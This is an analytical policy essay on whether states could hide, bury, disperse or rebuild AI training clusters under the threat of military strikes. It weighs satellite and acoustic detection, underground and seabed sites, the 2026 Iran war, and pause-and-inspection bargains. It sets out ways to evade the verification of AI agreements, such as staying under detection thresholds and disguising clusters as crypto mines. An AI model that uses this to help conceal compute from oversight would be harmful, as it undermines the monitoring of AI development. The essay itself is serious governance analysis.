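A small enrichment plant is easy to overlook. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, describes a 1,000-centrifuge plant that could make 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. It would use about 200 kilowatts and cover about 500 square metres. The nuclear analyst R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), wrote that a one-bomb-a-year plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

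The Anthropic-Amazon cluster at New Carlisle can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is more than the city of San Diego uses on average and about 5,000 times as much as Habib's plant.

Nearly all of this electricity leaves the site as heat. Accelerators use it to switch transistors and move data along wires, and both warm the chip. The finished weights store no significant energy, and the light that carries data out through fibre cables takes away very little. At full power, New Carlisle therefore gives off at least 1,037 megawatts of heat. Removing it with air that warms by 15°C would take about 57,000 cubic metres of air per second, enough to fill 23 Olympic swimming pools every second.

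A closer nuclear comparison is the gaseous diffusion plant, an older kind of enrichment plant that used much more electricity. The one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had 44 acres under a single roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, studied old satellite images of a diffusion plant in Ohio and estimated that activity inside typically made the roofs at least 10 to 15°C warmer than the outside air. Even a satellite with thermal pixels 120 metres wide could very likely show that such a plant was running, but centrifuge plants were too small and cool for this method. Cloud and wind also spoiled many images, and the owner could disguise the heat. Bernstein thought thermal images were better for prompting inspections than for replacing them.

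Newer satellites record much finer detail. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a commercial thermal image that shows a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. The site is probably one that uses 700 megawatts.

### How large a hidden cluster could be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that AI sites get harder to detect as they get smaller. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and is still mostly detectable from space if nobody tries to hide it, because its cooling towers look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 needs only the sort of chillers that hospitals and supermarkets have, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

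The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, though a determined owner may also be able to hide larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Sales records aren't enough to rule one out either, because about a million AI chips might have no traceable owner.

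A hidden site of that size would be far behind today's frontier clusters but could still be useful. The world's largest AI data centre in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. By the earlier calculation, that many chips could do 10²⁶ operations in about a month, more than Anthropic used to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. An owner who needs to finish one particular training run may therefore have a chance of doing so in secret, even if hiding a gigawatt cluster is unrealistic.

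The site would need about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A state might therefore be able to power the site without the public grid. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so after three years at that rate, the same computing power would need only about 32 megawatts.

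The computing capacity of the largest single site has grown faster than that, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If chip efficiency improves by a factor of 1.6 a year, the power needed to match the largest site roughly doubles annually. A hidden cluster that keeps up with rivals who build openly therefore gets harder to hide over time, even though a cluster of fixed ability gets easier to hide.

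### Hiding a cluster under the sea

Seawater could carry a cluster's heat away without satellites detecting it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a seabed training run using 100,000 H100s and finds that power and cooling would be manageable. In most open coastal water, currents would spread the heat so widely that the surface would warm by less than its natural variation. Underwater microphones could detect the hum of the transformers only within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres, and many ordinary installations sound similar.

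However, the chips would be very hard to maintain. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But nobody could repair a failed server without raising the whole capsule, and frontier training needs frequent repairs. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Many faults are in optical connections, which a technician often fixes by cleaning a fibre or plugging a part back in.

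An owner could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but that would be very expensive and cause long delays. The construction would also be easy to notice. Teague and colleagues estimate that the cluster would need 75 to 100 pods, and that only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the heavy power cables. They expect an owner who wants to hide a cluster to prefer an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where staff can reach the machines.

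### Hiding what a cluster is for

An owner can also leave the building in plain view and hide its purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten note that American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Like AI clusters, these mines draw a high, steady load, so someone who finds an unexplained heat source still has to work out what kind of chips are producing it.

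An AI cluster can also pass as a less worrying one, since outsiders often can't tell who uses a site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public sources to estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computers. They inferred from Huawei's documents that much of the campus is specialised for AI, but its servers suit both training and running large models.

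People with access to the site can learn more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the pattern of power use may distinguish developing AI from running finished models, and that inspections during construction could rule out hidden rooms. But an owner who has just lost a cluster is unlikely to welcome inspectors. Without inspections, a convincing disguise may lead the attacker to suspect every large data centre in the country, including those that only serve customers.

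Disguise gives no protection against an attacker willing to hit commercial sites, as Iran was in the Gulf. Keeping the location secret didn't work well there either. The Straits Times reports that in April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video showing a map of Stargate UAE, the first part of the planned Emirati campus, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base. Its location wasn't publicly known, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters. Once an attacker finds a cluster protected only by secrecy, it is as easy to destroy as any other.

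### Burying it

Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centres in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves. These are small by the standards of frontier training. One of the larger ones, the Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway, has an advertised potential capacity of about 200 megawatts, about a fifth of what New Carlisle's computers can draw.

*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports estimates from Larry Hall, who owns a bunker business in Kansas. Hall estimates that a nuclear-hardened underground data centre in the United States would cost more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as one above ground. It would take over three years to build, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary data centre. Most of Hall's clients want something smaller than an average data centre, so these figures are only a rough guide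 for a gigawatt cluster. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect burial to take three to five times as long as a normal build.

The delay from burying a cluster may matter more than the added cost. If burial doubled the $12 billion that Epoch AI allows for a one-gigawatt site's land, buildings, power and cooling, the total cost would rise by about a third, to $50 billion. Preventing the destruction of one unburied cluster would more than cover the extra $12 billion. But burial is slow, as Iran found at Pickaxe Mountain, and the owner gets no computing from the site until the work is finished.

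Rock and concrete can protect the accelerators, but the cluster still depends on the surface to release its heat and, usually, to bring in electricity. Cooling equipment and power lines also help an attacker find the site. They might even show that it is a data centre, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that methods for detecting underground construction may not tell a data centre from any other excavation.

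An attacker who can't reach the halls can therefore still shut them down. Iran Watch reports that many centrifuges at Fordow and Natanz presumably broke in the June 2025 strikes, either from direct hits or from vibration and the sudden loss of power. Accelerators don't spin, so a power cut should usually erase only the work done since the last checkpoint. Strong vibration could still damage racks and connections.

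If burial protects the chips, the owner has much less to replace after a strike. Suppose an attacker wrecks the surface equipment after every six months of operation, and the owner needs three months to restore it. The buried cluster then runs two-thirds of the time. An open cluster that loses everything after six months and takes 12 months to rebuild runs one-third of the time. To get the full benefit of burial, the owner needs spare transformers and chillers as well as a thick roof.

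### The UAE's revised plan

The Emirati campus shows how an owner might combine these methods. It was originally planned as a single site of 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi. According to The Straits Times, four people familiar with the project told Reuters that it will now probably become a network of data centres across the country, and that officials are considering putting some underground. Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, so those facilities would probably be in the north or northeast.

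The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, is expected to continue at the existing site with some protection against air attack. Its first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. The redesign includes air defences and is likely to include blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. Reuters couldn't determine how close the Emirati authorities were to settling on a new plan, or how it would affect costs and schedules. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and it kept the details under review.

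If the reports are right, the UAE has decided to get some computing early from a location Iran already knows rather than wait for the safer sites. It would put later capacity where a single attack could do less harm.

### Splitting it up

If the owner divides a cluster among ten distant sites, destroying one removes a tenth of the cluster's capacity. Whether this helps for long depends on how many strikes the attacker can carry out. Suppose one large site is struck on average once every six operating months and takes 12 months to rebuild, so it works a third of the time. If the attacker has to spread the same effort over ten sites, each might be struck only once in 60 operating months. With the same rebuild time, the sites would work 83% of the time on average. If the attacker can hit each of the ten sites as often as it would have hit the single one, the figure falls back to a third, and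 the owner has paid for ten sets of guards and air defences.

Since the Gulf strikes, ordinary businesses have also been expected to store data in more locations, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026), and the UAE may look abroad for sites. Extra copies protect the data but not the computing capacity.

Training across several sites is harder than storing copies, because the sites have to keep their weights in sync. In the simplest arrangement, each site works on different training data, and the sites exchange their proposed changes to the weights before every update. For a model with a trillion weights, each site has to send about two terabytes per update. That takes 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so communication alone would take about six months for 10,000 updates. Over links a thousand times faster, it would take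 less than five hours.

A company with its own fibre network can split a training run across data centres. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on chips in several data centres that updated the model together, according to its 2025 technical report. When a group of chips failed, training resumed on the others within tens of seconds and ran at about 97% of normal speed while the group recovered. Losing a whole data centre would slow the run much more, but the same approach could let it continue.

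An owner with slower links can let each site train alone for a while before combining the results. Exchanging changes once every 100 updates would cut those six months to about two days. The risk is that the sites' copies of the model drift apart and the model learns less from the same computation. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025) tested a method of this kind, called DiLoCo, and found that it improved relative to ordinary training as models got larger. The largest models tested had about 10 billion weights, a hundredth of the number in the example above, so the result is encouraging for a frontier developer but doesn't establish that the method works at that scale.

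Splitting a cluster can also make it less visible. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, says that data centres below 100 megawatts are less likely to attract reports but could add up to a significant amount of AI compute. Keeping each site below the 10-megawatt limit, though, would mean splitting a one-gigawatt cluster across more than 100 sites, each with its own deliveries, staff and network connections. An attacker who found one could try to trace the others through its suppliers and cables.

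The links between sites are also a weakness. If the sites share a network route or control system, one failure there can stop them all, much as the loss of two zones disrupted Amazon's services across its UAE region. Dispersal works best when each site can keep training without the others.

### Open or buried

Suppose an owner can rebuild in the open in 12 months, but the attacker destroys the site six months after each restart. A buried replacement with the same computing power would take 30 months, and the attacker wouldn't strike it.

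| Months since the first strike | Work done by the open site | Work done by the buried site |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 months | none |
| 30 | 6 months | none |
| 36 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 42 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 60 | 18 months | 30 months |
| 72 | 24 months | 42 months |

The buried site catches up with the open site at month 42 and stays ahead. By then, the open site has lost two complete sets of equipment, worth $76 billion at Epoch AI's price, and its owner is halfway through building a third.

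Even so, the owner might be right to build in the open. A four-month training run would finish in month 16 at the open site and month 34 at the buried one. If checkpoints are stored elsewhere, any run that needs up to 12 months of work finishes sooner in the open. A 12-month run finishes in month 36 there and month 42 underground. A 13-month run has to wait for the open site's third restart and finishes in month 49, six months later than it would underground.

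A deadline can therefore change which site is the better choice. If a rival is likely to reach the same capability in month 24, the buried site is useless for that race, however well it would run afterwards. The open site gives the owner six months of work by then, which may be enough. If the owner instead expects a contest lasting ten years, or needs to serve a finished model every day, the open site's earlier start matters much less.

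The largest clusters would also keep growing during construction. If the record for a single site continues to double every seven months, it will be 3.3 times as high after 12 months and about 20 times as high after 30. An owner can buy the accelerators late to get newer ones, but has to decide much earlier how much power and cooling to build. A buried site designed to match today's largest cluster could therefore be much smaller than the largest cluster by the time it opens.

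Better software favours the buried site. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a month of computing in the third year achieves far more than one in the second. Adjusted for this, the buried site's total work catches up with the open site's about a week after month 36 instead of at month 42. That helps an owner who wants the most capable model eventually, but not one who has to finish before month 30.

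The result also depends on the building times. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so 12 months may be realistic only where the foundations or grid connection have survived. If the open site took 20 months, the buried one would catch up at month 36. Burial could also take longer. If it took three to five times as long as a 12-month open rebuild, the buried site would catch up between month 48 and month 84.

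In the long run, the site that works more of the time is the one with the lower product of strike rate and rebuild time, λR. For the open site this is 12 ÷ 6, or 2. A buried site that takes 30 months to rebuild does better as long as it runs for more than 15 months, on average, between strikes:

| Average operating time between strikes on the buried site | Share of time it works |
|---|---|
| 10 months | 25% |
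| 15 months | 33% |
| 30 months | 50% |
| 60 months | 67% |

This assumes that a successful strike forces the owner to start again from nothing. If the tunnels survive, later repairs could be much quicker than the first build, and burial would be worthwhile even if strikes were more frequent.

But the owner has to finish the buried site first, and a 30-month project gives the attacker more time to interfere. If attacks on construction come at random, once every 60 months on average, a 12-month project has an 82% chance of avoiding them and a 30-month project has a 61% chance. The halls are also easier to hit before the roof is on. An owner who can afford both might run an open cluster, or several smaller ones, while building the buried site. The open sites could finish the urgent work and give the attacker other targets.

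## Whether an attacker can keep striking, and what could end the cycle

Whether an owner should build in the open or underground depends partly on how long the attacker can keep striking. To hold back a determined owner for years, the attacker needs a supply of weapons, bases within range, fresh intelligence on every new site, and a public that will tolerate the consequences.

### What a long campaign demands

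A strong air force could probably carry out enough strikes to keep hitting rebuilt sites. Suppose an owner has 30 sites and rebuilds each in 12 months, and the attacker hits each one a month after it restarts. The attacker then needs about 28 successful strikes a year. If the owner buries its accelerators and needs only three months to replace wrecked surface equipment, the attacker needs 90 a year. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) reports that, by the military's count, American forces hit 90 targets in Iran on the night of 8 July 2026. A country with working air defences would make each strike much harder.

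Repairs can be far cheaper than the strikes. Earlier in the 2026 war, American and Israeli forces had blocked the entrances to Iran's missile tunnels, leaving many of the missiles inside intact. Ynetnews reported that Iran reopened tunnels with bulldozers and debris trucks, and satellite images showed crews at work on 10 April, three days after President Trump announced a ceasefire. The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, put the early campaign at more than 20,000 strikes but quoted an official as saying Iran was "rebuilding everything". Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told the outlet that plants for advanced components such as carbon fibre could take months or years to restore, but that Iran may have stockpiled the components underground. A cluster's owner could likewise store spare accelerators underground.

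The attacker's forces also come under fire. In July an Iranian attack on an air base in Jordan killed two American troops, the first to die from Iranian fire since March. The United States had moved troops there because it seemed safer. According to The Week's *Two US troops killed in Jordan as Iranian drone attack shatters ceasefire* (2026), Iran was using cheap drones and missiles to deplete American interceptor stocks, and the deaths were a political risk for Trump as midterm elections approached.

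Even an attacker that can bear these costs has to succeed nearly every time, because the cluster's owner may need only one period of operation long enough to finish a training run. An attacker with a 90% chance of stopping each attempt has a 59% chance of stopping five in a row and a 35% chance of stopping ten.

### Mowing the grass

Israel has the best-developed doctrine for repeated strikes, which its strategists call "mowing the grass". Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir set it out in a 2014 article of that name, arguing that Israel can't soon end its conflicts with groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah by force or by negotiation. It therefore uses force from time to time to reduce their arsenals and gain a period of quiet, knowing that it will have to do so again.

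A few quiet years are useful even if they don't last, and the enemy has to spend them replacing what it lost. Israel carried out large operations in Gaza in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021. Critics answer that Hamas used the intervals to improve, that the bombing killed many civilians, and that Israel had no political plan to make the quiet last. On 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and the Israeli government then made destroying Hamas its goal. Defenders of the doctrine can blame the attack on failures of intelligence and border defence, but periodic strikes also rely on intelligence to show when the next one is due.

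Israel's attacks on Iran have followed a similar pattern, with bombing in October 2024, June 2025 and from February 2026. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, one of the inventors of MAIM, and his colleague Adam Khoja liken MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts".

The doctrine suits rockets better than AI. Israel can live with an enemy that has some rockets left, but an attacker that fears a particular model gains little from repeated strikes if the owner eventually finishes the model and copies the weights. A country can also rebuild its stock of compute much faster than an enemy under blockade can rebuild its arsenal. Periodic strikes make more sense for an attacker that needs only a limited delay, for example because it expects to reach the same capability itself within 18 months.

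### When both sides have nuclear weapons

Israel could plan to strike again because none of its targets could destroy it, but the United States and China can't plan that way against each other. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would probably be even more dangerous. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination through AI to the risk of nuclear war.

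Repeated strikes make a major war much more likely. If each round carries a 5% chance of starting one, a frightened government may accept the risk of a single round, but ten rounds carry about a 40% chance. The true risk per round is unknown and probably wouldn't stay constant. It could fall if each side learns that the other backs down, or rise if the target decides it has to retaliate to stop the next attack.

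Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI won't let a country safely disarm a nuclear rival, because the rival can use decoys, keep systems off networks, move its weapons unpredictably and find other ways to deliver them. If he's right, both sides have a reason to hold back. A rebuilt cluster wouldn't threaten the attacker's survival in the way MAIM supposes, but attacking it still might. Leaders act on what they believe, though, and Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

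Nuclear powers would therefore be more likely to repeat covert sabotage than open bombing. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation lose credibility when an attack is limited or deniable. A fire of unknown cause might not provoke retaliation, but a third fire at the same company would be hard to pass off as an accident.

### The proposal to rehearse an intervention

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought this problem into public debate in August 2026 with *Superpowers and AGI*, by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes. The paper assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. One of its nine recommendations is an exercise in which officials would work out under what conditions and by what means to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, and preparing to steal the technology if China gets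 it first.

*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes options for the country that is behind in AI, including physical infiltration and cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. It also notes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions".

Stokes went further at an online event on 4 September, according to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒. He said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary. He discussed measures ranging from diplomacy to military strikes on the Chinese data centres that train and run AGI, and acknowledged that strikes could lead to full-scale war between the two countries.

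William Hartung, an arms analyst at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, called the idea extremely reckless. He objected that the United States would risk war between two nuclear powers over data centres that only might be used for AGI. His objection would be even stronger after a first strike, because a rebuilt cluster may serve ordinary customers and the attacker would probably have fewer sources inside the country.

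Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's state-run *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war. He proposed hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and extending the retaliation to the American mainland, backed by a stronger nuclear arsenal. He said he didn't want war and that only the prospect of severe consequences would deter an attack. Hu is a commentator, not a policymaker, so his article is weak evidence of what Beijing would do, but American planners would have to take the response he describes seriously.

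Planning an exercise doesn't commit anyone to an attack, and it could persuade officials that strikes are a bad idea. For that to happen, the players should have to decide what to do a year after the first strike, when China has rebuilt part of its capacity in places they can't find and has had time to prepare its retaliation. CNAS itself thinks AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. If so, the United States would have some time to respond in other ways, and a second strike is harder to justify than a first one might seem to be.

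### MAIM after the first strike

Critics of MAIM argue that a determined rival would carry on. Wildeford and Delaney note that an owner can rebuild a destroyed data centre, move training elsewhere or put it underground. They also see no clear red line, because AI develops in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. After a strike, the attacker faces the same difficulty again and has to decide whether new foundations, new servers or a new training run should trigger another.

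In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race to superintelligence creates the danger of attack, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They propose containing that danger with MAIM's escalation ladder and with talks about red lines and inspections. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act.

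They also deny that MAIM has to stop a rival altogether. A country that races on must spend money and effort protecting itself, and it may choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking its rivals. The delay only has to last "some years", until the rivals have built a verification system. Rebuilding may also be harder than the critics suggest, because large clusters give off too much heat to bury easily and the chip supply chain is fragile. The modelled delay of roughly one to five years gives this reply some support, although the longer delays depend on attacking early or also hitting chip factories.

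Another of their arguments is weaker after a strike. They say that a country that hardens its sites and refuses to negotiate reveals its belligerent intentions. Heavy hardening may be a bad sign before any attack, but almost any owner would want more protection after one. The UAE is considering underground halls for a largely commercial campus because Iran has threatened it, so an attacker could infer little about an owner's intentions from a buried replacement.

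A strike could also make the delay it causes less useful. Knowing that its rival is willing to bomb it, the owner would probably scatter the project, put it under military control and give priority to whatever might prevent the next attack. That would leave its researchers less time for safety work and make its government less willing to accept inspectors. Iraq and Iran both became harder to observe after attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja can answer that "an opaque, heavily hardened race" is exactly what they expect without deterrence, and that a successful threat never has to be carried out. This is a reasonable defence of making the threat. But if the threat fails and the rival attacks, the critics have the better argument, because the attack makes the secrecy that MAIM is supposed to prevent more likely.

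A reply defending MAIM, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that states could agree to keep their projects vulnerable, perhaps by concentrating their compute and disclosing how much they have, where it is and what it is being used for. The owner of a bombed cluster would then rebuild openly and without much protection, as a sign of good faith. Few governments would agree to that without getting something in return.

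### What the two sides could trade

The owner could pause rebuilding in exchange for a promise of no further strikes. For example, the owner might value a working month of the cluster at $5 billion and see an even chance of another strike, which would destroy $38 billion of equipment and delay the cluster by another 12 months. Its expected loss would be $49 billion, so it would accept a pause of up to 9.8 months. The attacker might see an 80% chance of causing a 12-month delay, value each month of delay at $2 billion and need to spend $5 billion on the attack. Its expected net gain would be $14.2 billion, so it would accept a pause of at least 7.1 months. A pause of between 7.1 and 9.8 months would therefore suit both sides, provided the attacker keeps its promise when the pause ends.

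The best moment for a pause may be just before the servers go in. At that point the owner of a one-gigawatt site has finished the building, power and cooling but has only $12 billion at risk, and the cluster can't compute anything without accelerators. If talks fail, the owner can finish within a couple of months. The attacker would have that much warning, but only if inspectors can enter, because satellite images don't show what is under the roof.

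Inspection could also continue after the cluster restarts. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections. Inspectors might confirm that a site serves customers, or that it isn't running fully automated AI research.

The owner could instead accept a limit that outsiders can verify, such as a maximum number of accelerators or a ban on fast links between halls. A fixed limit would lose its effect as algorithms improve, so the two sides would have to keep lowering it or agree on an expiry date.

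### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Iran tried something similar for Iran's nuclear programme. On 17 June 2026 Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-paragraph memorandum meant to end the war and start 60 days of talks. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) published the terms, as did Axios' *READ* (2026), which transcribed an American official reading the memorandum to reporters.

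| What could prevent another strike | What the memorandum provided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| A promise not to attack | The two countries and their allies would end military operations permanently and stop threatening force | Whether Israel had to comply |
| A pause in rebuilding | Iran would maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme | Whether repairs and tunnelling counted as changes |
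| Inspection | The two sides would set up a body to monitor the deal, and the IAEA would supervise the dilution of enriched uranium | When inspectors could enter the bombed sites |
| A limit on use | Iran would not acquire nuclear weapons | Whether Iran could enrich uranium, and how much |

In return for the nuclear pause, the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region. The memorandum also let Iran sell oil, and raised the prospect of ending all sanctions and of a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion.

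The promise not to attack was weak from the start. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the deal did not bind his country. It was Israel that had bombed Taleghan 2 twice. Trump threatened to resume attacks if the talks failed, although the memorandum ruled out threats of force.

Plans for inspections were no firmer. The memorandum made further talks depend on progress with the ceasefire, shipping, oil sales and frozen funds, but not on access for inspectors. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Iran just basically put its wish list into this’*, reported criticism that the memorandum excused Iran's nuclear treaty violations until a final deal. On 24 June an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there was no plan to let inspectors into the bombed sites before a final deal. The head of the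 IAEA said the same day that inspections would happen and that the two sides would soon agree on dates and places.

### Repairs during the talks

Iran kept working at two sites while the memorandum was in force. Images analysed for CNN showed continued repairs at Taleghan 2, according to i24NEWS's *Satellite imagery shows Iran continued rebuilding nuclear weapons facility* (2026). In *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, accused Iran of breaking the agreement by building at Pickaxe Mountain.

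Whether either activity broke the agreement depends on what "status quo" means. If it means the condition of each site on 17 June, sealing the holes in a bombed roof changes it. If it means carrying on as before, the work may have been allowed, because Iran had been tunnelling at Pickaxe Mountain for almost six years and crews at Taleghan 2 had begun clearing debris before the signing. Crissy wrote only that the repairs "could constitute a breach". Iran also left its three main plants in ruins, which a government could cite as evidence of compliance. There were no inspectors at the sites and no working body to settle disputes, so each side could believe its own reading.

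The ceasefire ended over attacks on shipping before anyone resolved this. In late June the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two vessels in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated, but negotiators still met again in Doha. The memorandum required only that Iran use its "best efforts", another vague term, to give ships safe passage, and more attacks on ships followed in July. On 8 July, three weeks after the signing, Trump said the ceasefire was over. He also said he wasn't sure he still wanted a deal, according to Associated Press' *New attacks raise questions about what comes next in the Iran war* (2026). CNN published its pictures of Taleghan 2 two days later. American officials may have seen the repairs earlier in their own satellite images, but the public dispute was about the strait. A week later, few observers expected the exchange of strikes to change either side's mind (The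 Irish Times' *Iran and US strike sites* (2026)).

The memorandum therefore ended too soon to show whether a pause in rebuilding can hold. It does show the risk of tying such a pause to a wider settlement, because a dispute over ships ended the whole deal, including Iran's protection from attack. An agreement about an AI cluster would be more likely to hold if it listed the sites covered, stated which repairs the owner could make, and let inspectors in before talks on other matters began. But a separate agreement would also offer the owner less. Iran accepted the nuclear pause in a package with oil sales and an end to the American blockade, and it might have refused without them.

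### Openness with and without an agreement

When inspectors enter a rebuilt cluster, the attacker learns what the cluster is for, which may remove the attacker's reason to strike, but also learns how to destroy the site.

Suppose an attack costs $10 billion. A successful attack would prevent $40 billion of harm if the cluster served a project the attacker fears, and no harm otherwise.

| What the attacker can see | Chance that a strike succeeds | Chance it gives that the project is dangerous | Expected benefit of a strike |
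|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 60% | 50% | $12 billion |
| The layout but not the purpose | 90% | 50% | $18 billion |
| Both, and the use looks harmless | 90% | 10% | $3.6 billion |
| The layout only, after inspectors have left | 90% | 30% | $10.8 billion |

The attacker strikes in every case except the third. An agreement also gives the attacker more to lose by striking, because it would forfeit whatever the owner had given it in return. Once the agreement collapses, the attacker grows more suspicious again and still has the floor plans. In the last case, if the owner had never let inspectors in and the attacker were equally suspicious, the attacker would expect a benefit of only $7.2 billion from striking and would not strike. An owner that doubts an agreement will last therefore has a sound reason to refuse inspection, even if it has nothing to hide. Iran gives much the same reason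 for keeping the IAEA out while it faces military threats.

The danger is smaller for a large cluster above ground. Its location, cooling and power supply are already visible from space, so inspectors would tell the attacker a lot about the cluster's purpose but little more that would help it plan a strike. They could also report on how the owner uses the chips without recording where the cables run. An owner that has hidden its cluster gives up much more, because a single visit reveals the location, and the owner can't make it secret again if the agreement fails.
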